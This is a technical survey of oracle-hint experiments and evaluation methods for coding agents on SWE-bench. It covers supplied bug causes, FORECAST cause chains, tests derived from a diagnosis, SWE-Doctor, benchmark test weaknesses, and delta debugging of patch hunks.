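Xinyu Shi and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna either the files that the reference patch changes, the functions or classes it changes, a description of the cause, or both the functions or classes and the cause. The descriptions were written by a model that could see the reference patch and was told to leave out locations and fixes.

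| Tasks | Unaided | Files | Functions or classes | Cause | Functions or classes, and cause | Net share of unaided failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified (500) | 73.4% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 25% |
| Verified, location clues removed (500) | 68.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 81.4% | 41% |
| Multimodal (480) | 33.3% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 40.0% | 42.1% | 13% |
| Pro, bugs only (221) | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% | 5% |

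The last column is the gain from supplying both location and cause, divided by the share of tasks the agent failed unaided. For the original Verified tasks, this is (80.0 − 73.4) / (100 − 73.4), or about 25%. This is a net figure because a hint can also make the agent fail tasks it would otherwise have solved.

Giving the agent the correct files raised its score on the original Verified tasks by only 0.8 points, or four tasks. It had already opened a correct file in 99.0% of its unaided runs, so the hint rarely added information. Stating the cause helped more than naming the functions or classes, and doing both helped most. Even with both, about three quarters of the unaided failures remained. This fits TRAJEVAL's finding that strong models usually fail after reaching the right functions.

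Bug reports often reveal the bug's location, for example by naming a function. After GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote all 500 reports to remove direct location clues, the agent solved fewer tasks without hints, and every kind of hint helped more.

With both hints, the agent did slightly better on the rewritten reports (81.4%) than on the originals (80.0%), although the rewritten reports should contain less information. The difference is seven tasks, so it may be chance. The model that rewrote the reports could see the reference patch, so it may also have made some of them clearer.

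The difference between giving the agent the location and giving it the cause was clearest on SWE-bench Multimodal, whose bug reports include images. Giving the agent the right functions or classes added 1.9 points, and giving it the cause added 6.7. The agent still failed 58% of these tasks when it had both.

On Pro, giving the agent the cause as well as the functions or classes produced no further gain. The total gain from both was only six tasks, and each condition ran once, so chance could account for this. Reference patches in this subset also change more files, 3.85 on average compared with 1.25 in Verified, so an agent that understands the cause has more work left to do. The agent also seems to have made less use of the descriptions. The cause alone reduced the tokens used for repair by 24.3% on the original Verified tasks but by only 3.8% on Pro.

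### Second attempts and placebos

*RGFL* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a fixed repair pipeline, but only on bugs that the pipeline had failed to repair. Given the correct files, the pipeline repaired 14 of the 28 bugs for which it had picked the wrong ones. Given the correct files and code elements, such as functions, it repaired 29 of the 111 bugs for which it had picked the wrong elements. It had failed to repair another 21 bugs despite finding the correct file, element and line.

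The rescue rates probably overstate the value of the information because, as with Wang and colleagues' replays, a second try alone might have repaired some of these bugs. The test included only bugs the agent had already failed to repair, so chance could only add repairs. Xinyu Shi and colleagues reran all the tasks, including those the agent had solved unaided, so chance gains and losses should roughly cancel.

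A random location can serve as a placebo, separating the effect of the information from the effect of another try. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) compared edits at the location that a failing test pointed to with edits at a random location. Edits at the indicated location did better, by 11 to 1, across all the models, which had 24 to 32 billion parameters. The difference was not significant for any single model, and Jha calls the effect suggestive. The comparison had few cases because only 9.0% of the failing programs came with a visible failing test that could indicate a location.

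### Confirming the right files

Kim and colleagues tested a hint that left the search to the agent. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the reference patch changes, a message confirmed that the file was relevant. The message appeared in 490 of the 500 tasks in Verified. Pass@1 rose from 66.0% to 70.6%, a net recovery of about 14% of the failures without the hint.

Surprisingly, confirming a file helped more here than naming it did in the experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna. The different models and agent frameworks may fully explain this, but confirmation could also discourage the agent from leaving the right file. In about a fifth of its failures in the same framework, GPT-5 had seen the right functions but then made most of its edits elsewhere.

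Kim and colleagues also tried a version that needs no reference patch. It confirmed a file if at least three of six other models had opened it while working on the same task. The reference patch changes only 52.4% of the files chosen this way. Pass@1 still rose by 3.0 points to 69.0%, although chance could plausibly explain the increase (p = 0.08).

In this version, GPT-5 solved 39 of the 170 tasks it had failed unaided (23%), but it also failed 24 that it had solved before. The net recovery was only 9%, which doesn't show how many results changed in each direction.

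A signal that is wrong about half the time produces two thirds of the gain, so some of the original hint's benefit may come from receiving encouragement, regardless of whether it is correct. Confirming randomly chosen files would test this, but neither version of the experiment included that control.

### Cause chains from test runs

Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, report much larger gains from a program called FORECAST, which computes a diagnosis without a language model. It runs the tests that fail on the buggy code and a selection of those that pass, and records details such as which conditions held, which values variables took and which functions called each other. It then looks for details that distinguish the failing runs from the passing ones, and scores each of them as

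(tp·tn − fp·fn) / √((tp + fp)(tp + fn)(tn + fp)(tn + fn))

Here tp is the number of observations from failing runs in which the detail is present, and fn is the number in which it is absent. For passing runs, these numbers are fp and tn. A detail that is present in every failing observation and no passing one scores 1, and a detail unrelated to failure scores 0. FORECAST arranges up to ten of the highest-scoring details in the order they occurred and adds this cause chain to the bug report.

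Despite the name, the chain doesn't establish causes. In the paper's example, a calculator program adds when it should subtract, so 2 − 3 gives 5. The chain includes a call to the subtraction method that occurs only in a failing run, which is a useful clue. But its highest-scoring entry concerns the left operand of a multiplication, which is unrelated to the bug. The chain omits the faulty line because a passing test, 1 − 0, also runs it.

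Smytzek and colleagues gave these chains to five agents on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents resolved an average of 48.5% of tasks without the chains and 70.9% with them. With Qwen3.5, the average rose from 31.2% to 56.1%. The net gains equal 43% and 36%, respectively, of the tasks the agents failed without the chains. All five agents improved with both models, by 8.3 to 45.0 percentage points.

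The researchers also replaced the chain with other information to find out which parts of it mattered. The table shows how many of the 300 tasks each of two agents running Qwen3.5 resolved. The first two rows are averages of three runs.

| Added to the bug report | mini-swe-agent | RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118.0 | 51.7 |
| The bug's own cause chain | 198.3 | 173.0 |
| The chain of another bug in the same project | 119 | 54 |
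| The same causes in random order | 150 | 96 |
| Only the locations in the chain | 125 | 66 |
| The failing tests and their output | 150 | not run |
| The chain, the failing tests and their output | 234 | not run |

Another bug's chain is a good placebo because it looks just as technical and is about as long. It had practically no effect, so the agents weren't benefiting merely from a longer or more authoritative-sounding prompt. Shuffling the causes removed about 60% of the gain, and keeping only the locations removed about 90%. Much of the value must therefore come from the chain's description of what happened at each place and in what order. This agrees with the smaller benefit of locations in the GPT-5.6 Luna experiments.

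The researchers inspected the chains for 50 resolved tasks from each of two setups and found that about half contained no cause near the fault. Across all 300 tasks, 55% of the chains named a file that the developers had changed. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents gained 23.7 points on the tasks whose chains named such a file and 20.7 on the rest, so naming the right file made little difference.

FORECAST gives an agent evidence from which to work out its own diagnosis, so it is not quite an oracle for the cause. The large gains suggest that unaided agents often failed because they didn't understand the bug, and that they could write the repair once they had better evidence.

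### Why FORECAST's gains are larger

Much of the difference between FORECAST's results and those with GPT-5.6 Luna comes from the choice of agents and models. The GPT-5.6 Luna experiment used mini-swe-agent, also one of FORECAST's five agents. In FORECAST, mini-swe-agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 168 to 201 resolved tasks, a net recovery of 33 of its 132 failures. GPT-5.6 Luna, given the correct functions or classes and the cause, recovered a net 33 of 133 on the original Verified tasks. The match is partly coincidence because the tasks and hints differ, but it shows that FORECAST's higher average depends on other agents and on Qwen3.5.

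RepairAgent contributed most to that average. With Claude Haiku 4.5, its success rate rose from 44.3% to 89.3%. RepairAgent can run the developers' tests during the repair, and it submits a patch only if the patch passes them. Those tests also decide whether the task counts as resolved, so its success rate isn't comparable with that of an agent that never sees them. The other four agents together still made a large gain, from 49.5% to 66.3%.

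The models also had more room to improve. Smytzek and colleagues ran both without extended reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Luna ran at medium reasoning effort. A model that reasons at length before acting may work out some of the information in a chain on its own, and would then gain less from being given the chain.

The choice of benchmark seems less important. Lite shares 93 tasks with Verified, whose bug reports people have checked for clarity. On these tasks, the chains raised the average by 20.9 points to 86.7% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and by 28.1 points to 73.3% with Qwen3.5. The gains therefore weren't limited to unclear reports.

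A more serious concern is that FORECAST derives its chains from the developers' tests, which SWE-bench normally hides from the agent, so a chain can reveal what those tests do. Showing mini-swe-agent the tests and their output, without a chain, produced 40% of the chain's gain. But access to the tests can't explain all of the gain, because RepairAgent could already run them and still gained the most.

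The researchers also checked whether the chains gave away the fix. Four chains either stated a condition on a line the developers edited or contained a value found only in the lines the developers added. The researchers examined all four and found that none stated the fix.

In ordinary use, somebody would first have to write a test that reproduces the bug. Smytzek and colleagues didn't evaluate chains from model-written tests, and a test that misses the bug or fails for an unrelated reason would presumably produce a much worse chain.

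### What a supplied cause gives away

Some of the causes given to GPT-5.6 Luna may have hinted at the fix. The model that wrote them could see the reference patch, and it may not always have followed the instruction to leave out the fix. Any hints would have left the agent with less to work out than if it had been given only the cause.

This is hard to prevent, because a precise diagnosis often implies its repair. Tamoyan and colleagues give an example from the astronomy library Astropy, where properties (methods that behave like stored values) failed to inherit their documentation. Their tool's diagnosis was that a check for functions returns false for properties, so the code skips them. A reader will probably extend the check to properties, although the diagnosis doesn't propose that. In the cache bug, "the key leaves out the language" still allows the mistake in hunk A, while "the site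 builds the key before it knows the language" almost rules it out. Both descriptions are true, but an experiment that used the longer one would recover more failures.

A fairer experiment might use descriptions of the cause at several levels of detail, written by people or models that hadn't seen the patch. Someone would still have to check that the descriptions were true. If the repair rate varied greatly with the level of detail, no single figure could measure how much knowing the cause helps.

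### What the tests require

An agent can also know the cause and fail because the hidden tests demand something the bug report never mentioned. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, provide indirect evidence of how much this matters. They supplied agents with five kinds of information from the benchmarks' own tests and reference patches:

- the hidden tests that reproduce the bug
- the existing tests that must keep passing
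- the locations of the edits
- the function calls that lead to the failure
- the function calls that the reference patch adds or changes

The reproduction tests helped most on all three benchmarks in the study. Edit locations ranked second on Verified and fourth on the other two. With all five kinds of information, agents solved at least 97% of tasks in every combination of model and benchmark. This shows that the models were able to write the code for nearly all the tasks. Because the agents had the tests and many ingredients of the fix, it doesn't show that understanding a bug is enough to repair it.

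Li and colleagues then replaced the source code of the reproduction tests with plain-language requirements, and the benefit fell by only 4%. They conclude that agents gain from clear requirements and don't depend on leaked test details. But a model wrote the requirements from the hidden tests, so they could still contain such details, like a parameter name or error message that nobody could have inferred from the bug report.

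Unfair tests probably also affect the 100 Verified tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna failed when given both the location and the cause. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in about 82 Verified tasks. The number of those among the 100 is unknown, but unfair tests could account for a substantial part of the failures.

The tests can also pass incomplete patches. Smytzek and colleagues compared 100 passing patches from FORECAST runs with the developers' fixes and judged that 12 missed part of what the developers intended. This is a rough estimate, because a single person judged the patches and knew that the agents had received a chain. Still, some of the failures that become passes with a hint may be only partly repaired.

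### What oracle experiments imply for consistency

GPT-5.6 Luna still failed 20.0% of the original Verified tasks when given the correct functions or classes and the cause. It failed 47.1% of the Pro subset and 57.9% of Multimodal under the same conditions. If the descriptions conveyed only the cause, these rates would be upper limits on how often the agent knows where and why a bug occurs but can't repair it, since unfair tests can add failures unrelated to the agent's ability. Any hint of the fix in the descriptions would make the true limits higher.

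These limits apply to a cause that someone else supplied. An agent may treat its own conclusion differently, since it has seen the evidence and may have considered alternatives. It may also be less sure of that conclusion. Li and colleagues told their agents to trust the supplied information fully, and an agent has no comparable reason to trust its own hypothesis that much.

In another version of the experiment, one run collected the information and a second run used it to attempt the repair. When the same model did both, success rose by at most 4% over an ordinary run. So a correct hint seems to help mainly by replacing a wrong or incomplete diagnosis, and its benefit is weak evidence of how agents act on diagnoses they got right.

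Nor does a repair rate show whether any particular patch follows the supplied cause, since consistent and inconsistent patches can both pass or fail.

The patches from these experiments would still be useful for measuring consistency. Every run has a short written cause, so nobody has to search thousands of tokens of reasoning for the diagnosis. A reader could check whether each patch, passing or failing, changes the mechanism described in the supplied cause. The reader would also have to check whether the agent accepted that cause, because a patch that departs from it is not a mismatch if the agent rejected it.

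## Tests written from the diagnosis

A diagnosis that names a mechanism predicts more failures than the one in the bug report. If pages in different languages share a cache key, French visitors should get English versions of the contact page and the price list as well as the home page. Researchers can write tests for these predicted failures and run them on the agent's patch. A patch that removes the mechanism should pass all the tests, while one that fixes only the reported failure should fail some of them.

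### From a mechanism to a test

The procedure has four steps:

1. State the mechanism as a condition under which the program should fail.
2. Find inputs or callers that meet the condition but don't appear in the bug report.
3. Write a test for each one and check that it fails on the old code.
4. Run the tests on the patched code.

In the cache bug, the agent's diagnosis is that make_key leaves out the user's language. The program should therefore fail whenever two visitors request the same address in different languages while the first visitor's page is still in the cache. The report mentions only the home page, so a derived test can use another one:

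```python
def test_contact_page_language():
    open_page("/contact", language="en")
    page = open_page("/contact", language="fr")
    assert page.language == "fr"
```

This test fails on the old code, as the diagnosis predicts. It also fails on Patch 1 and Patch 2, which keep only the home page out of the cache. Both patches pass the test that came with the report.

To expose a symptom fix, a test has to vary something that the diagnosis treats as irrelevant but the fix might depend on, which here is the choice of page. Opening the home page first in French and then in English also meets the condition in the diagnosis, but both patches pass because the home page no longer uses the cache.

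A control test that leaves out the condition also helps. Opening the contact page in French with an empty cache should work on the old code. If it doesn't, the site may have no French contact page, and the main test would then fail regardless of the cache.

Some diagnoses give researchers nothing to test. "The fault is in make_key" names a place but doesn't say when the program will fail. A misspelled error message has a clear cause but probably no consequences beyond the one in the report.

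### Reading the results

| Old code | Patched code | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Supports both the diagnosis and the patch |
| Fails | Fails | Counts against the patch |
| Passes | Passes | Counts against the diagnosis |
| Passes | Fails | Counts against the diagnosis, and the patch may have broken something |

Suppose the agent had blamed the bug on pages staying in the cache too long. If that were the cause, a French visitor who reopens a French page late in its cache lifetime would get a bad page, even if nobody had requested it in English. When a test of this case runs on the old code, the page comes back in French, so the test passes and counts against the diagnosis.

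But a false diagnosis can also lead to correct predictions. Someone who blames the cache lifetime might predict that a French visitor will get an English page cached for an earlier visitor, and the contact-page test would confirm this. A test's failure on the old code strongly supports a diagnosis only if the test would be expected to pass under rival explanations.

These interpretations also assume that the test does what its author intended. If the project switches off caching while tests run, the contact-page test will pass on the old code even though the diagnosis is correct. If the test crashes before it opens a page, it will fail on every version, so someone has to read the failure message as well as the pass or fail result.

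On a benchmark, researchers can also run the test on the reference patch. If the test fails on the old code and the agent's patch but passes on the reference patch, that is good evidence that the agent left part of the bug in place. If it fails on the reference patch too, either the test is wrong or the developers' fix is incomplete.

Tests written from the diagnosis avoid the two main errors of comparing locations. A patch that gives each language its own cache passes the contact-page test without editing make_key, while hunk A fails it despite editing the function the agent named. But a test of behaviour can't always show how a patch works. Switching off the cache for the whole site would pass every language test without changing the key. A test that calls make_key directly and compares the keys for two languages would catch that patch, but it would also reject the separate caches. A failed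 test is therefore stronger evidence of a mismatch than a passed test is of consistency.

### SWE-Doctor

Tests can also encourage partial fixes. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested mini-swe-agent, running GPT-5.4, on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. This agent normally begins by writing a reproduction test. The researchers replaced that step with one of three specialized test generators, and the agent then edited the code until the supplied test passed.

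| Source of the test | Tests that reproduced the bug | Bugs resolved |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | not reported | 74 |
| e-Otter++ | 50 | 71 |
| Issue2Test | 42 | 71 |
| AssertFlip | 70 | 73 |

None of the generators helped overall. Even on the bugs that a generator's test reproduced, the agent's results changed by only −1, 0 and +2 bugs. Guo and colleagues read the cases where the agent did worse with a valid test and repeatedly found that the test covered one symptom and the agent stopped once that symptom was gone.

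The bug in django-13512 closely resembles the cache bug. Django's admin pages displayed Chinese text in a JSON field as escape codes, because the function that converts the value to text escapes such characters by default. Two code paths call it, one for the editable form and one for the read-only display. The test from e-Otter++ opened only the form. The agent changed the call there and submitted its patch after the test passed, but the read-only page still showed escape codes. A test writer who started from the mechanism would have looked for the function's other callers and found the second path.

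Guo and colleagues then built SWE-Doctor, which works in three stages. First, a language model splits the bug report into requirements and writes a test for each, revising the test until it fails for the intended reason. Next, an agent runs each test in a debugger, works backward from the failure, and records a diagnosis with the suspected location, how the failure spread, and the values it observed. The tool rejects any diagnosis without evidence from a run. Finally, mini-swe-agent receives the requirements and diagnoses, writes a patch, and checks the patch against all of them before submitting.

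SWE-Doctor writes its tests from the bug report and then bases its diagnosis on those tests, which reverses the procedure described above. The report for the cache bug mentions only the home page, so SWE-Doctor might never test another page. The debugger could reveal that the cache key lacks the language, but no stage is designed to write further tests based on that discovery.

The table shows average success rates across five models:

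| Bugs | SWE-Doctor | mini-swe-agent | live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified (436) | 75.7% | 73.7% | 71.8% |
| Pro, Python only (107) | 59.4% | 50.5% | 51.4% |

SWE-Doctor did best with every model on both benchmarks, at an average cost of $0.43 per bug on Verified compared with $0.23 for mini-swe-agent.

Guo and colleagues tested which stages mattered by removing them one at a time on 50 bugs from Pro, using GPT-5.4-mini. The full SWE-Doctor resolved 28 bugs, compared with 24 without the debugging stage and 23 or 24 when one of the older generators supplied a single test. Mini-swe-agent alone resolved 22. Across five repeated runs, SWE-Doctor averaged 54.0% and mini-swe-agent 42.4%, so the overall advantage is probably real.

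The researchers also conclude that writing several tests helps mainly when the tests reproduce the bug, and that the debugger helps mainly when they don't. The evidence for the first claim is very thin. Without the debugger, SWE-Doctor resolved nine of the 15 bugs its tests reproduced (60.0%), while mini-swe-agent resolved eight (53.3%). The debugger's contribution rests on a difference of four bugs out of 32.

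SWE-Doctor writes down a diagnosis before any patch exists, so its records would suit a study of consistency.

### How often generated tests reproduce the bug

A derived test is useful only if a model can write it correctly. Most of the evidence on whether models can do this comes from reproduction tests, which are probably easier to write because the bug report describes the failure. *SWT-bench*, which adapts SWE-bench to this task, counts a test as successful if it fails before the reference patch and passes afterward (*Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection*, 2025).

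Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026) report in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* that, with GPT-5-mini, OpenHands succeeded on 62.4% of SWT-bench Verified tasks and AssertFlip on 45.5%. With GPT-5.4, AssertFlip succeeded 70 times out of 100, which suggests that stronger models do better, although the samples differ.

Cai and colleagues set a task closer to writing derived tests. For 832 Java bugs, they gave models the faulty functions and the tests that exposed the bug, and asked for additional tests that would expose it. Only 30.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's tests were valid, 34.6% of DeepSeek-R1's and 48.4% of GPT-5's. The models couldn't run code, so an agent that can would presumably do better.

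How tests go wrong matters as much as how often, because a bad test can look like evidence. Cai and colleagues classified 185 faulty tests by hand. In 46 of them, the model left out a condition needed to trigger the bug, so the test passed on the buggy code. Someone using the table of outcomes would wrongly count those tests against the diagnosis.

Filippelli and colleagues examined 435 failed tests from two tools and two models. In 120 cases the test environment broke before the test ran, and in 101 the test misused a library. Only 19 failures came from misunderstanding what the bug report required. A test that breaks during setup will fail on both the old and the patched code, so it will seem to count against a correct patch. Running the test on the reference patch would expose most of these errors, but outside a benchmark there is no reference patch.

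*ReProAgent* (2026) describes a tool that bases its tests on an analysis of the root cause. The tool is meant to reproduce the reported bug rather than predict others. Few if any published studies seem to have used an agent's own diagnosis to predict new failures and then tested the same agent's patch for them.

### Why the benchmark's own tests are not enough

SWE-bench's tests come from the developers' pull requests, and developers write them to check one particular fix. The tests may not cover the cases that would distinguish that fix from one that only removes the symptom.

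Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write additional tests for the tasks in Lite and Verified. They ran each test on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests, and two of the researchers reviewed any case where the results differed. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. On those tasks, the new tests exposed 170 of 599 passing patches in Lite and 92 of 584 in Verified as wrong. (The paper's headline figure of 345 wrong patches also includes errors by the program that reads the test logs.)

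One of these tasks comes from seaborn, a Python library for charts, where a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test used data with missing values in both x and y. An agent from IBM removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. Its patch passed the original test but failed when only x had a missing value. A test writer working from the mechanism would have thought of this case, because one missing value makes an x-y pair unusable.

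*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, found far more wrong patches. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code connected to the reference patch. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches, and new tests targeted any that passed the existing ones. The final tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents on Verified that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Scores fell by a similar amount on a sample of 150 tasks from Pro, so harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests.

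The share of passing patches that are wrong is uncertain. On the same 11,041 patches, UTBoost's tests rejected only 105, about 1%. Stronger tests can also be too strict. In 53 of the 500 tasks, SWE-ABS at first produced tests that required details of the reference patch, and the researchers corrected those tests by hand. Excluding those tasks lowers the rejected share to 15.2%, still much higher than UTBoost's figure.

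The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and classed 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. These patches are worth comparing with the agent's diagnosis, because if the diagnosis covered the missed cases, the agent didn't carry out its own explanation. *TestJack* (2026) has a benchmark-auditing model look for incomplete fixes too, including changes made in only one of several similar code paths, as in django-13512.

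Even these stronger tests measure only whether a patch is correct, so checking whether it matches the agent's diagnosis still requires a test based on that diagnosis.

### When one model writes the diagnosis, the test and the patch

Suppose the agent that wrote hunk A also writes the derived test. It believes that the visitor's language is already set when the site calls make_key. It therefore builds two requests by hand, sets one to English and the other to French, and checks that make_key returns different keys. The test fails on the old code and passes on Patch 2, which seems to support both the diagnosis and the patch. But on the real site, the language is still empty when make_key runs, so the edit is useless, and the test misses this because the agent based it on the same false belief. A test that opens pages as a visitor would is safer, because the site then determines the order of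 the calls.

Nine of the 185 faulty tests that Cai and colleagues classified passed on the model's own patch and failed on the developers' fix. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) shows two cases, from Django and SymPy, in which a model's tests passed on its own incorrect patch.

A second agent could write the tests, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that this helps only if the second agent doesn't adopt the first agent's misreading from its code or explanation. That is difficult when the tests are derived from the diagnosis, because the second agent has to read it. The second agent can at least write the tests without seeing the patch.

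Hiding the patch from the test writer seems worthwhile. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty solutions to programming exercises and asked models to write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently of it. Both rates are low partly because the researchers selected faults that were hard to detect.

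Tests written without seeing the code can still be poor. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote sets of tests from a specification alone. A correct human-written implementation passed only 30% to 56% of each model's sets. The sets rejected 13% to 84% of wrong implementations. Claude Fable 5's sets were the least likely to reject the correct code but also caught the fewest wrong implementations, although the result for wrong implementations comes from only seven repositories.

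Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, compared models' own tests with those of an independent writer. Their tasks involved repairing programs after an upgrade to Python, Node.js or SQLite. Each model wrote test inputs before attempting the repair. GPT-5.6 Luna also wrote inputs without seeing the program or the possible repairs. The table shows the share of each model's wrong repairs that passed:

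| Model that wrote the repair | With its own test inputs | With the independent writer's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.0% | 17.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 32.6% | 5.4% |

The test writer's ability seems to have mattered more in this result than its independence, because GPT-5.6 Luna was also the strongest model in the study. When Chen and colleagues then tried every model's inputs on every model's repairs, wrong repairs passed 16.1% of the time with inputs by the same model and 18.7% with inputs by a different one. This comparison was small, covering only the 21 tasks for which all the models had produced valid inputs, and the researchers hadn't planned it in advance.

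The result may not carry over to ordinary bugs. The models in this comparison wrote only the inputs, and the old program supplied the correct outputs, so a model that misread the task couldn't write its mistake into the expected answer. When the old program has the bug, the test writer has to decide what the right answer is, so a shared misunderstanding can do more harm.

Researchers can also check a test by running it on code they know is wrong. *OmniCode* (2026) accepts a model's tests only if they pass on the correct patch and fail on every patch in a set of plausible wrong ones. A model writes some of these wrong patches by adding common mistakes to the correct one. To check a test derived from a diagnosis, researchers can use a wrong patch that deliberately fixes only the symptom, which they can write without the reference patch.

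In the cache bug, Patch 1 would serve this purpose. Both the contact-page test and the flawed test that calls make_key directly reject it because it leaves the key unchanged. Exposing the flawed test requires a second wrong patch like hunk A, which changes the named function without affecting the running site. An agent that is mistaken about the order of the calls is unlikely to think of such a patch, so someone else should write the wrong patches.

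## Removing parts of a patch to see which part fixes the failure

Removing hunks from a patch can show which of them make the reported test pass. A test written from the diagnosis can show that the patch leaves the mechanism in place, but it doesn't identify these hunks. To find them, a researcher applies some of the patch's hunks to the old code, leaves out the rest and reruns the failing test, then repeats this with different selections. The researcher can then check whether the hunks that the pass depends on are the ones the diagnosis calls for.

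### Delta debugging

Delta debugging is the standard way to choose which parts of a patch to test. Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, developed it for the opposite problem, finding which change broke a working program. Two releases of the debugger GDB differed by 178,000 lines, and Zeller's tool traced a failure to a single change within a few hours. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describe ddmin, a version that shrinks an input that makes a program fail. It cut an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser to one line in 57 tests.

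The same algorithm works on a patch if the code passes the test with the full patch applied and fails it without the patch. The patch has k hunks, which the algorithm divides into n parts, starting with n = 2.

1. Split the current hunks into n parts of about equal size.
2. Apply each part alone and run the test. If a part passes, keep only that part, set n to 2 and go back to step 1.
3. If no part passes, test each complement, meaning all the current hunks except one part. If a complement passes, keep it, lower n by one (but not below 2) and go back to step 1.
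4. If no complement passes either, double n, up to the number of current hunks, and go back to step 1. If every part is already a single hunk, stop.

ddmin tests both small parts of the patch and their complements, which are the patch with one part removed. A small part that passes shrinks the patch quickly, but a large complement is more likely to contain hunks that only work together.

The result is 1-minimal, meaning the test passes but would fail if any single hunk were removed. Removing two or more hunks at once might still leave a passing patch. To rule that out, a researcher might have to test all 2ᵏ selections, whereas ddmin needs at most k² + 3k tests. If one hunk is enough, and every selection that includes it passes, ddmin needs at most 2 log₂ k tests.

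This is how ddmin handles Patch 2 from the invented cache bug:

| Run | Hunks applied | Reported test | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | Fails | |
| 2 | C, D | Fails | Split into single hunks |
| 3 | A | Fails | |
| 4 | B | Fails | |
| 5 | C | Fails | |
| 6 | D | Fails | Try the complements |
| 7 | B, C, D | Passes | Drop A |
| 8 | B, D | Passes | Drop C |

The algorithm repeats some selections, such as C and D after run 7, but it can reuse the earlier results. It stops with B and D after eight distinct test runs.

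Hunks B and D keep the home page out of the cache but don't change the key, which was the cause given in the diagnosis. Hunk A makes the edit that follows from the diagnosis, but it doesn't contribute to the fix. A comparison of locations could not show this, because it gave Patch 2 a full score for editing make_key.

If someone has already decided which hunks match the diagnosis, two runs are enough for a quick check:

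| Matching hunks alone | All other hunks | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | The edit that the diagnosis calls for produces the pass. |
| Fail | Pass | Something else produces the pass, as in Patch 2. |
| Pass | Pass | The patch contains two separate ways to pass the test. |
| Fail | Fail | The matching hunks need some of the others, which may be ordinary supporting edits. |

Sorting the hunks takes judgment, so it is best done before anyone has seen the test results.

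### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Leave-one-out removal is simpler than ddmin. It removes each hunk from the full patch in turn, restoring it before removing the next. Patch 2 still passes when A or C is removed, but fails when B or D is removed. This gives the same answer as ddmin in four runs instead of eight.

Leave-one-out gives the wrong result when a patch contains two fixes that each work alone. Suppose hunk A read the language directly from the visitor's browser settings, so that the new key worked. The test would then still pass after removing any single hunk, so all four would be classified as unneeded, although removing them all would bring the bug back.

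On the same patch, ddmin returns only one of the two fixes, and the order of the hunks decides which. If A and B come first, ddmin returns A, and the patch looks consistent with the diagnosis. If the order is B, D, A, C, it returns B and D, and the patch looks inconsistent. For a program with several harmful changes, Zeller advises undoing the set that the algorithm found and running it again. For a patch, this means removing the hunks that ddmin returned and, if the rest still passes, running ddmin on the rest. A patch with four hunks has only 14 selections besides the full patch and the empty one, so a researcher could also test them all.

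Shapley values divide the credit for a fix among the patch's hunks. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. A hunk's value is based on every possible order of adding the hunks one at a time. It is the share of orders in which adding that hunk makes a failing test pass, minus the share in which adding it makes a passing test fail.

In Patch 2, the test starts to pass once both B and D have been added. Each is the later of the two in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. With the working version of A, only the order of A, B and D matters, which gives six cases. A makes the test pass in the four cases where it isn't last, so it gets 4/6. B makes it pass only in the order D, B, A, and D only in the order B, D, A, so they get 1/6 each.

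| Hunk | Patch 2, leave-one-out | Patch 2, Shapley | Working A, leave-one-out | Working A, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unneeded | 0 | Unneeded | 2/3 |
| B | Needed | 1/2 | Unneeded | 1/6 |
| C | Unneeded | 0 | Unneeded | 0 |
| D | Needed | 1/2 | Unneeded | 1/6 |

The Shapley values show that A matters in the modified patch, which leave-one-out misses. But A's value of 2/3 doesn't mean that A did two thirds of the repair, since A alone would have been enough. Exact values also require a result for every selection of hunks, or 1,024 results for ten hunks, though a random sample of orders gives an estimate. If all those results are available, listing every set of hunks that is enough to pass seems more useful for a consistency check, because "either A, or B with D" is easier to compare with a diagnosis than a set of fractions.

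### Dependent hunks and unreliable tests

Many selections of hunks don't produce a working program. *Beyond Accuracy* gives the example of a hunk that changes a method's signature, which needs matching changes to every call. Zeller distinguishes three kinds of failure: a change can't be applied without an earlier one, the program doesn't build, or it builds but doesn't run properly. The algorithm treats these results as unresolved and tries other selections, which requires more runs.

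When hunks depend on each other, the result can also include irrelevant code. Suppose a patch contains B, D and two hunks that rename a helper function and update its only caller. Removing only one of the renaming hunks crashes the site, but removing both does no harm. If the hunks are in the order B, rename, D, update, ddmin tests ten selections, finds none that passes and returns all four hunks. The result is 1-minimal, even though the renaming has nothing to do with the fix. Leave-one-out has the same problem. Zeller recommends keeping related changes together, such as those that affect the same function or mention the same name. Treating the renaming as one unit would solve the problem here.

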